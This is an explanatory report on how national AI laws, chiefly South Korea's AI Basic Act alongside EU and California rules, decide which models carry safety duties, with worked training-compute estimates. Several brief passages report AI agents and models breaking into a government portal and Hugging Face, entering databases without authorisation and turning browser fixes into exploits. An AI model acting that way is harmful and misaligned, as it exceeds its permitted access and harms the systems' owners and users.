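# How national AI laws outside the US and EU define which models carry safety duties

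## What makes an AI law apply to a model

An AI law is a statute that governs how companies build, sell or use artificial intelligence. A growing number of these laws contain safety duties, legal requirements to assess, reduce, monitor or report the harm that an AI model or system may do. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have such laws, and John Bailey compares the three state statutes in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Outside the US and EU, South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, and China, Japan and Vietnam have their own rules. The Australian government is drafting duties for developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time.

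Governments don't want to regulate a spam filter the same way as a leading chatbot, so a law that imposes safety duties needs a trigger: a fact about a model, a system, a use or a company that makes a legal duty apply. These triggers determine in which countries a company must assess its model's risks, report incidents or submit to testing.

Recent events have made it more pressing to settle which models these laws cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, notes that models have already exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered external databases without authorisation. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser) broke into an Australian government portal.

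### Duties, models and developers

Suppose a company in Toronto trains a large language model, and a firm in Busan buys access to it and builds a service that marks secondary-school essays. Korean law might put duties on the Toronto company, the Busan firm, both or neither. To tell which, we have to separate a few things that news reports tend to treat as one.

If the Busan firm prints "marked by AI" at the foot of each essay, it has performed a transparency duty, which it can do without finding out whether the service marks some pupils unfairly. The EU's transparency rules, in force since August 2026, are mostly of this sort. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that providers must design chatbots so that users know they are talking to a machine, and must put machine-readable marks into generated images and audio. A safety duty requires more work.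 김 (2026) reports in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, for ZDNet Korea, that Article 32 of the Korean Act requires a business to identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and runs the AI, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The lawyer Andrew Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, counts three tracks in the statute: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and wider governance duties for high-impact systems in sensitive fields.

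A law can impose safety duties even if its title suggests only transparency rules. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act", requires developers to publish information such as a model's release date and the languages it supports. It also requires large developers to write and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every developer above the statute's compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

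A second distinction is between the model, which is the trained network, and the system, which is the product around it, including its tools, interface and instructions. The essay marker is a system, and the Toronto company trained a model. The EU definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, relies on this distinction because it describes a model that can perform many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many downstream systems. The computation used in training is a property of the model and stays the same in every product, but the harm the model can do depends on the product. The same model might be able to break into a server if it has a browser and a code interpreter, but not if it can only answer in a chat window.

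In practice, lawmakers mix criteria for models with criteria for systems. Korea's safety duties apply to systems, but one of the conditions is the amount of computation used in training. The EU's rules on systemic risk apply to models. Under the European Commission's guidance on AI agents, however, a model's autonomy and use of tools are factors that can decide whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

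The third distinction is between the developer, who trains the model, and the deployer, the business that puts it to use. The EU calls them providers and deployers, while the Korean Act, in Eichen's account, calls them AI developers and AI-using business operators. In the California statute, "deploy" means making a frontier model available to a third party, so the developer is the one who deploys. The division matters because the two businesses know different things. The Busan firm cannot measure the computation behind the Toronto model, and the Toronto company may not know that its model is marking exams. EU transparency law divides the duties accordingly. In 高's example, a shop that reads customers' facial expressions by camera to choose which advertisements to show them must put up the notice, while the company that makes a generative tool must build in the marks.

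### The kinds of trigger

Lawmakers have used six kinds of fact.

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a quantity, not a speed. South Korea's line is at least 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, as the law firm Cooley (2026) reports.
- Capability or expected harm looks to what the model can do or what damage might follow. The EU test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", judged with benchmarks and other technical tools.
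- Field of use looks to the job. Korea's list of fields for high-impact AI includes the assessment of school pupils, in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation of the Act.
- Reach to the public looks to the audience. A foreign company with no address in Korea must appoint a representative there if it has a million daily users in the country, according to Eichen, and China applies special rules to public services that can sway opinion.
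- Size of the company looks to its money. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.
- Designation is a decision by a minister or regulator that a named model or class of models falls under the law. The European Commission can make one on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

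For comparison, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page still includes this threshold in its text of 27 July 2026. California sets its threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26 FLOP, and the California Department of Technology still gives that figure as the legal definition.

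Both numbers could change. The department must give the state legislature its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the EU's 2023 figure, which tens of models were expected to pass within months, but that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

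The department's instructions are useful beyond California because they list what makes a good trigger. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. A company budgets for its training run, so it knows in advance roughly how much compute it will use, though working out the exact figure takes some care. Compute is harder for outsiders to verify, since the developer holds the records.

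Capability is closer to what legislators worry about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, and experts may interpret the same test results differently. Field of use is easy to recognise, but developers may not know it if their customers do not report back. Revenue is simple to check, at least for a listed company, but a small company can also train a dangerous model. California's legislators recorded in their findings that models from smaller companies may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. Designation can cover a model that meets none of the fixed criteria, but it leaves developers unsure whether the law applies to their model until the decision is made.

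### "All of these" and "any of these"

Most laws combine several triggers, and how they combine them matters at least as much as the numerical thresholds they set. Korea's decree sets three conditions for high-performance AI, the usual name for systems under the Article 32 safety duties. The system's training compute must reach 10^26 FLOP, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and there must be a concern that it will affect life, physical safety or basic rights widely and seriously. 김 states explicitly that a system must meet all three. By contrast, under Article 51 of the EU Act, a model poses systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions", which are high-impact capabilities or an equivalent decision by the Commission.

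In a hypothetical set of twenty models, eight pass a compute threshold, six use the most advanced technology and five pose a risk of widespread, serious harm. A law that requires all three criteria would cover at most five of these models and possibly none, while a law that requires any one of them would cover between eight and nineteen. Real models with the most compute also tend to be the most advanced, so the gap between the two laws may be narrower in practice, but it will not disappear.

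The choice also determines whether the developer or the regulator has the harder argument to make. Under a test like Korea's, a developer needs to defeat only one condition and will naturally pick the vaguest, whereas under a test like the EU's it has to defeat every one. The EU's compute threshold also helps the regulator somewhat, because a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the relevant capabilities and the regulator need not first run benchmarks to show them. A model below the threshold can still be brought under the rules by evaluation or a Commission decision.

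Short summaries often omit these details. Cooley says the Korean ministry's notice designates systems at or above 10^26 FLOP as high-performance AI but mentions no further conditions, so a reader relying on that summary would expect the law to cover more than it does. Europe also has a compute threshold and Korea also has a list of sensitive uses, so Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* seems to us to oversimplify when it says that Europe regulates by application and Korea by technical threshold.

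California instead adds duties at each threshold. A company that crosses the compute threshold becomes a "frontier developer", which must publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. If it also crosses the revenue threshold, it becomes a "large frontier developer" and takes on the risk framework and the regular summaries of its risk assessments as well. Duties can also add up in Korea, but the two tests there are separate. One system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, two sets of requirements apply to it. Both sets could apply to the essay marker if the Toronto model were large enough.

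### Five questions for any law

The company in Toronto can put the same five questions to every country's law.

1. Does it reach a foreign developer? Often it does. Eichen writes that the Korean Act expressly covers foreign entities whose AI systems may affect users in Korea, and the law firm Baker Botts describes the draft decree as reaching conduct abroad that affects the domestic market. Under the EU's transparency rules it can be enough that an organisation in the EU uses the output. Australia's government plans to apply its duties to frontier companies that want to do business in the country, which may be a narrower test: a company with no Australian customers might fall outside it even if its agent caused damage there. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* page advises American firms to check their compliance before they launch in Korea.

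2. Does it reach a model that the company has not released, or uses only in-house? Lawmakers have usually had products in mind, and the EU definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, explains why this is a live issue. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's own technical report gave the broadest confirmed role to a research model that existed only inside OpenAI. Andrš warns companies against assuming that such models escape the EU Act. The California statute is clearer, since a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the line. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless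 they set another reasonable schedule.

3. What is the trigger? Where there are several, the company needs to know whether it must meet all of them or any, and whether each is a fact about the model, the system, the use or the company itself.

4. Who decides that the trigger is met? It may be the developer, doing its own sums, or a regulator, or a minister. New York has begun registering the companies its law will cover when it takes effect in 2027, 김 reports, so the state will at least have a list. Where the developer alone decides, a mistake may come to light only after something has gone wrong. Official guidance helps less than one might hope: the Korean ministry's guidelines, Eichen notes, interpret the law without binding anyone. And a number in a statute does not end the discussion, for Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still list the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions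 California faces as it puts its law into practice.

5. What duty follows, and with what penalty? New York will allow 72 hours for reporting a serious safety incident where California ordinarily allows 15 days. In California a breach can cost $1 million per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025). It matters too whether anyone can enforce the duty yet. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the EU AI Office gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, recounts. The Hugging Face break-in fell just before that date. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament,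 complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

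## Working out a model's training compute, and what a compute line misses

The Toronto company's engineers can estimate their model's training compute on the back of an envelope. They need to know how many parameters the network has (the adjustable values that training sets) and how many tokens it read in training (a token is a word or a piece of one). The rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

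The active parameters are those the network uses on each token. In a dense network, the simplest kind, every parameter is active.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, the network multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then compares the network's guess with the real next token and works backwards through the layers, doing two calculations that are each about as big as the forward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other works out how much each parameter should change. Together they add four operations, for a total of six.

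The rule leaves out the compute used for attention, the step that compares tokens with one another, which rises with the length of the text. Developers limit this compute by doing most of the training on short stretches of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes one model trained on 5.03 trillion tokens in stretches of 8,192, and on only about 0.6 trillion more in stretches of 40,000 and then 128,000. The error is usually small and matters only for a model close to a legal compute line.

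Suppose the Toronto model is dense, has a trillion parameters (10^12), and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13). Its training compute is then 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nine times the EU's figure but 10% below the 10^26 threshold in South Korea and California. The company then adds reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. If this adds 20%, or 1.8 × 10^25, the total comes to 1.08 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold even though its parameter count and original training data are unchanged.

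### Models that use only part of themselves

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into small sub-networks, or "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. The compute estimate for such a model should count only the parameters active on each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion total parameters, 37 billion active on each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Training compute is therefore 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much, and would wrongly place the model above the EU's line.

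The same arithmetic works for later models. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) give the figures for Chinese models, and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) give them for two Korean models. All of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained network.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | 10^26 is larger by |
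|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^23 | 110 times |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 59 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 40 times |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 34 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10 times |

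Both Korean models are "sovereign AI" projects, meant to give the country capable models of its own, and both are far below Korea's compute line. The table's figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about a tenth of 10^26 but only 3% below the EU's line of 10^25, and it covers only pretraining.

### Starting from the chips instead

Outsiders often don't know the token count, but they may know what hardware ran and for how long. They can then estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds each one ran, each chip's peak operations per second, and the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve.

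The two methods give consistent estimates for DeepSeek-V3. Its full training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about 10^10 seconds. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, puts the chip's peak at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and typical utilisation at 15–35%. The chips would have done 9.9 × 10^24 operations at peak speed, so typical utilisation gives between 1.5 and 3.5 × 10^24. The estimate from the parameter count, 3.3 × 10^24, is near the top of that range and implies a utilisation of about a third.

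The choice of peak speed can distort the estimate. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and an H800 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. An auditor who used the 8-bit peak instead of the 16-bit one, without changing the assumed utilisation, would get about twice the compute. Chip-hours without the details of the run therefore give a range, and if that range includes the legal threshold, the auditor can't tell whether the model is above it.

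Hardware figures are better for judging how rare a run of 10^26 FLOP is. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimates that the largest site at the time could do more than 20 such runs a month. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so that site could train a model up to the Korean line of 10^26 FLOP in roughly a week. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut that time to less than a day.

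### What belongs in the count

Both methods depend on agreement about which operations count as training. In 2024, disagreement over whether to include post-training would have made little difference to the total. DeepSeek-V3's post-training, which covers everything done after the main training run, took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours, less than 0.2%.

Developers have since moved much more of their effort into post-training. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks the main reason is that OpenAI got better returns from post-training than from making the model bigger. Compute for reinforcement learning is hard to count. The model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, which takes about two operations per active parameter per token, and a lab may discard many attempts. It is unclear whether the discarded ones count as training. Chip-hours are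 also less helpful, because utilisation falls to 5–20% during reinforcement learning, by Epoch AI's figures. An auditor who assumed 35% would overstate the compute by a factor of about 2 to 7. California's statute counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and South Korea has its own counting rules.

Synthetic data raises the same problem one step earlier. *Kimi K2* describes a large pipeline for generating practice material on tool use. If an older model of the same size generated 5 trillion of the Toronto model's 15 trillion tokens, generating them took 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 FLOP. Adding that to the original 9 × 10^25, and leaving out the reinforcement learning, gives exactly 10^26. That total would meet South Korea's threshold, which is "at least" 10^26, but not California's, which is "more than" 10^26.

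Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, also complicates the count. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained DeepSeek-V4 to imitate them all. Upstage did the same with twelve specialists for Solar Open 2. Counting only the final student leaves out the compute used to train its teachers. But if the teacher's compute always counts, a small phone model taught by a 10^26 FLOP model is also assigned that 10^26 FLOP, and a law meant for a handful of developers covers thousands of small products. Adding the teacher's compute to the student's can also count the same training twice. DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 from one of its R1 models, but it had built R1 by further training V3, so both totals could include the V3 pretraining. Whether the specialists and the distillation count could decide DeepSeek-V4-Pro's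 legal position in Europe, since they would take it past 10^25 FLOP if they added more than about 3% to its training compute.

Suppose next that the Busan firm fine-tunes the Toronto model, training it further on marked essays with 10^20 FLOP. The resulting model has taken 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP to train in total, but the firm itself used only a tiny fraction of that. Epoch AI leaves such variants out of its count of large models, and it reads the European discussions as moving toward the same approach, so long as the changes don't significantly alter the risk. That seems sensible for essay marking, but less so where the fine-tuning removes safeguards, which can also take little compute. When a developer reuses only part of a model, it is even harder to say how much of the older model's compute should count. About 2.3% of Solar Open 2's parameters, for example, started out with values from its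 predecessor.

Merging can take a model over a compute line with almost no additional compute. The *K2-Horizon* team trained one expert in following instructions and another in science and engineering, both from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model). It then merged them by "task arithmetic", which amounts to adding both experts' changes to the shared checkpoint. Suppose a company does this with a base model trained on 8 × 10^25 FLOP and two branches that each add 1.5 × 10^25. Each branch alone has 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP behind it, but the merged model has 1.1 × 10^26, which puts it over a 10^26 line.

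Computation used to run a model doesn't count as training compute under any interpretation, but it affects what the model can do. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used about a quarter as much training compute as the larger model in its series. When it is allowed to reason for longer before answering, it gets comparable results on reasoning tasks, though it still trails on factual knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. A customer can extend that reasoning years after the developer calculated the model's training compute.

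### Which models are over the lines

The leading closed developers mostly don't publish parameter or token counts, so the public figures are estimates. In a list running to mid-2025, Epoch AI identifies 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, both at 3.8 × 10^25, and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. Only two have a figure above 10^26. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, which it rates as a high-precision estimate, and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, which it rates as speculative. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they reach it.

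When a developer discloses too little about how it trained a model, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model was over the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP.

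In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and Epoch estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the largest run of late 2026 is several times bigger than Grok 4's, and nobody outside the company that trained it has a reliable figure for it.

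A developer's flagship model has not always been the one trained with the most compute. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-5 took less, then OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 was probably below the Korean and Californian compute thresholds. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute again.

The best open-weight models with published figures used at most a tenth of 10^26 operations in training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) may have used more. With 104 billion active parameters, it would pass 10^25 at about 16 trillion training tokens, roughly the number used for Kimi K2, but would need 160 trillion to reach 10^26. The capability gap between open-weight and closed models is much smaller. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's combined index. The lag on cyber tasks is six to seven months, according to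 Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the leading open-weight model on those tasks is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

### The case for compute lines

A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a regulator can prepare before the model exists. Compute is also a tolerable proxy for capability. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) points out that models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks. This also makes it hard to stay under the line without giving something up, since a company that trains less gets a weaker model.

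A compute line resists deliberate evasion fairly well, but ordinary engineering can move models below it. Some evasion at the edge is unavoidable, since a company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP can stop at 9.9 × 10^25, just under a 10^26 line, and lose hardly anything. Techniques that lower the count without lowering ability much, above all mixture-of-experts designs and distillation, are a more serious problem. Developers adopted these to save money and would use them even if there were no law.

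### Capability per FLOP keeps rising

DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the other open models of its day, including Llama 3.1-405B, with less than a tenth of Llama's training compute. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that is on a par with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's but activates at most 16 billion parameters per token, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did a year earlier. If other developers sustained that rate of improvement, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 4 × 10^25 in a year and 6.4 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's line.

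More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the disappointment over GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

Defenders of compute lines can reply that the leading companies use the new techniques too and have more chips, so the models with the most compute should still tend to be the most capable. I think this supports using a compute line to identify the most capable models. But it doesn't help a legislator who is worried about a particular danger, such as a model's ability to break into computers, because developers need less compute to reach that ability as techniques improve.

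Some evidence for the worry comes from GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment, published in October 2026, in which the model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

The reply is that if open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in cyber ability, governments and software companies can use the closed models that do cross the compute line to see early what is coming. That's a real benefit, but it depends on the closed models' developers reporting what they find, and half a year is not long to change how the world patches its browsers.

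### Too many models, or too few

A fixed line can also come to cover too many models as training compute grows. In 2020 only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP, but developers released over 40 at that scale in 2023. Epoch AI reported these counts in an early survey and warned that thresholds might have to rise. In 2025 it projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious case, 80 in its aggressive one) and 235 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

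Regulators have reason to raise the compute line as computing power grows, but also to lower it as efficiency improves. A regulator that raises the line to keep its caseload manageable stops supervising models that can do everything last year's frontier models could. Leaving the line where it is means supervising some fairly ordinary products and still missing GLM-5.3's successors if they are efficient enough.

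Lawmakers could set a threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, for instance by covering every model trained with more than a tenth of that run's compute. Epoch AI's median projection is that only about 11 new models would fall in that range in 2030, few enough for a small office to handle. But a developer would then need to know the size of its biggest competitor's training run, which is usually secret. Unless a regulator collected the figures and published the threshold each year, developers could no longer tell from their own records whether a model was covered, which was the reason for using compute.

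### Would another trigger do better?

*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, urges the Korean parliament to drop the compute threshold altogether because "compute use is not a reliable predictor of risk." It recommends that the country's AI safety institute instead test models after deployment and publish the failures.

Testing directly measures the capabilities people fear. A cyber test would flag GLM-5.3 whatever its training compute. But the result depends on how hard the tester tries, and a larger thinking budget can change a score considerably, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a legal test would have to specify that budget and many other details. The bigger weakness of ITIF's version is timing, because it tests models after deployment. By then people have already copied an open-weight model, and a model that stays inside the company, like the OpenAI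 research model in the Hugging Face break-in, would never be tested. Tests during training would help with both problems, but the law would then need a way to determine who must run them, and compute is the obvious candidate.

Company size looks like a crude trigger, but one based on a developer's total spending on compute would cover more than final training runs. Epoch AI found that those runs account for only a minority of the compute AI companies use for research and development, with the rest going to work such as experiments and generating synthetic data. Counting all of it would end most disputes about what counts as training, and would also cover models that the developer never releases. However, a spending trigger would miss efficient small developers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A threshold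 high enough to exempt start-ups might well exempt Zhipu AI too, which is now called Z.ai and made GLM-5.3. ITIF objects to size triggers for a different reason. It wants oversight to depend on the risk of the system, and it would scrap the revenue and user thresholds that determine which foreign companies must appoint a Korean representative.

A minister with the power to designate models could name GLM-5.3 the week after the Firefox result, without knowing how many tokens it was trained on. But the minister needs evidence first. If the model is open-weight, the decision can bind the developer but can't recall copies already downloaded. The lag between closed and open models helps a little, because an official who sees a dangerous ability appear in a closed model has some months to prepare for an open model with the same ability.

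Compute is not enough by itself, but none of these seems good enough to replace it. A test or a designation can cover models that a compute threshold misses only if meeting any one trigger is enough for the law to apply. Under a law like South Korea's, which requires a model to meet every condition, a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP is exempt from the safety duties whatever its test results.

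## South Korea's three-part test for high-performance AI

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act puts safety duties on a business only if its AI exceeds a compute threshold, uses the most advanced technology, and poses a risk of broad and serious harm. The Toronto company's model, at 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds the threshold, but the company may still have no duties under the article if the model doesn't meet the other two conditions. To check those, a compliance officer has to read four texts that differ in legal force.

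The Act sets out the duties under the heading "Obligation to ensure AI safety", as translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Article 24 of the enforcement decree sets the conditions under which they apply, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) summarises. The Act and the decree are both binding and took effect on 22 January 2026. On the same day, the Ministry of Science and ICT released safety guidelines, which Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes as a reference document that the ministry may revise.

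Article 32 also leaves the details of how businesses carry out the duties to a ministerial notice, which will be binding but was still a draft on 24 August 2026, the date of BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026). BSA, the Business Software Alliance, is a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It is an interested party and wants the ministry to postpone the notice, but it quotes the draft closely enough to show how the test would work.

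Later changes to the decree, planned for 21 July 2026, deal with matters other than the three-part test. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) lists among these changes a wider definition of people who have trouble accessing AI, which includes jobseekers and farmers, and a procedure for giving AI products priority in public procurement.

### Three conditions, often reported as one

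An AI falls under Article 32 only if it meets all three conditions in the decree. Its cumulative training compute must be at least 10^26 FLOP. In BSA's English translation, it must also be "constructed and operated" using the "most advanced AI technology", and it must threaten a "widespread and significant impact on human life, physical safety and fundamental rights".

Read strictly, the "and" in that last phrase would exclude a model that threatened only basic rights, for instance by enabling mass surveillance. The Korean version of BSA's filing, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), also uses "and" (및). Lawyers don't seem to read the condition that strictly. Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration both shorten it to effects on fundamental rights, which would be strange if danger to life were a separate requirement.

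Cooley's summary gives only the compute threshold because it relied on the ministry's announcement of a draft decree, when the test was in a different form. According to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*, the September 2025 draft left further criteria for the minister to set by notice. Baker Botts describes an early draft of the notice that would itself have defined the covered systems. By January, the decree contained all three conditions. BSA sets them out correctly, but writes two pages later that any AI trained above 10^26 FLOP "will be considered in-scope".

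Other summaries mistake the threshold, a total number of operations, for a speed. Eichen gives it as 10^26 floating-point operations per second, and Asia Business Daily writes "FLOPS", the usual abbreviation for that unit of speed, though it also calls the figure cumulative. An Nvidia H800 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second, so reaching 10^26 per second would take about 100 billion chips, and Article 32 would never apply. But 100,000 H800s at 35% utilisation could perform a total of 10^26 operations in a little over a month.

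### What counts toward 10^26

The developer calculates the training compute, and Article 3(2) of the draft notice requires it to include "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". This clearly covers the Toronto company's reinforcement learning. It probably also covers the 10^25 FLOP that an older model might have used to generate synthetic text for the training set, since it would be odd to count computation for cleaning data but not for producing it. Including both raises the Toronto company's total to 1.18 × 10^26 FLOP.

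The draft then lets the developer exclude computation that "made no substantial contribution to the actual improvement of the AI's capabilities". A crashed run that engineers restarted from an earlier checkpoint seems a fair candidate. Discarded attempts in reinforcement learning are harder to classify. They teach the model nothing directly, but the lab had to generate them to find the attempts worth keeping.

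If the ministry decides that synthetic data does not count, the Toronto company's total returns to 1.08 × 10^26 operations. To get below the 10^26 threshold, the company would then need to subtract a little over 8 × 10^24 operations, or about 44% of its reinforcement learning. If half the reinforcement learning attempts were discarded, excluding them would bring the total below the threshold. A second company with identical logs would stay above it if a more cautious lawyer counted the discarded attempts.

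BSA has a good argument for asking the ministry to define "substantial contribution", because a company can hardly be expected to budget for a legal duty that depends on how it later describes its failed experiments. Few companies are affected, though. Whether failed runs count matters only to developers near the compute threshold, not to those at a tenth of it or five times it.

The draft passages that BSA quotes don't make clear whether a distilled model's "cumulative" compute includes the compute used to train its teacher model. Read literally, "any training-related computation" might include it, but the other two conditions would exclude most of the small models that would then meet the compute condition.

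### What makes technology "most advanced"

The "most advanced AI technology" condition has no numerical threshold. Much of BSA's filing is about undefined terms, but it doesn't address this one, perhaps because a vague condition gives BSA's members grounds to contest coverage.

The Toronto company could contest this by arguing that it spent a great deal of compute on old technology, since its model is dense and many recent developers use mixture-of-experts designs. An official would presumably answer that the model's performance is what matters, and cite the company's own advertisements to show that it doesn't market the model as outdated. But the decree uses the word "technology", so the official would have to explain why a benchmark score counts as a technology.

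A more serious difficulty is that a model usually starts to fall behind its rivals within months, although its training compute never goes down. If "constructed and operated" means that a developer must both build and run the model with the most advanced technology, a model could leave the scope of Article 32 as soon as better ones arrive, even if millions of people still use it. If the technology only has to be the most advanced when the developer builds the model, the duties last for the model's whole life. The second reading seems preferable for a safety law, because a model doesn't become less able to do harm when a competitor releases a better one. But the wording gives some support to the first reading, and a developer with an ageing model would argue for it.

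### When is the harm broad and serious?

The decree requires only a risk of harm, so harm need not have occurred. Under Article 2 of the draft notice, risk combines the likelihood that someone's life, body or fundamental rights will be infringed with how severe the harm could be. An unlikely harm can therefore count if it would be severe enough.

The condition covers many kinds of harm, since BSA points out that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include equality, free choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property. A model that could empty bank accounts across the country would threaten property on a large scale, so it would seem to qualify even if it endangered no one's life. But the impact must be both widespread and serious. An essay-marking model that was slightly unfair to every pupil in Busan, or that ruined a single pupil's chances, would not obviously meet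 both requirements.

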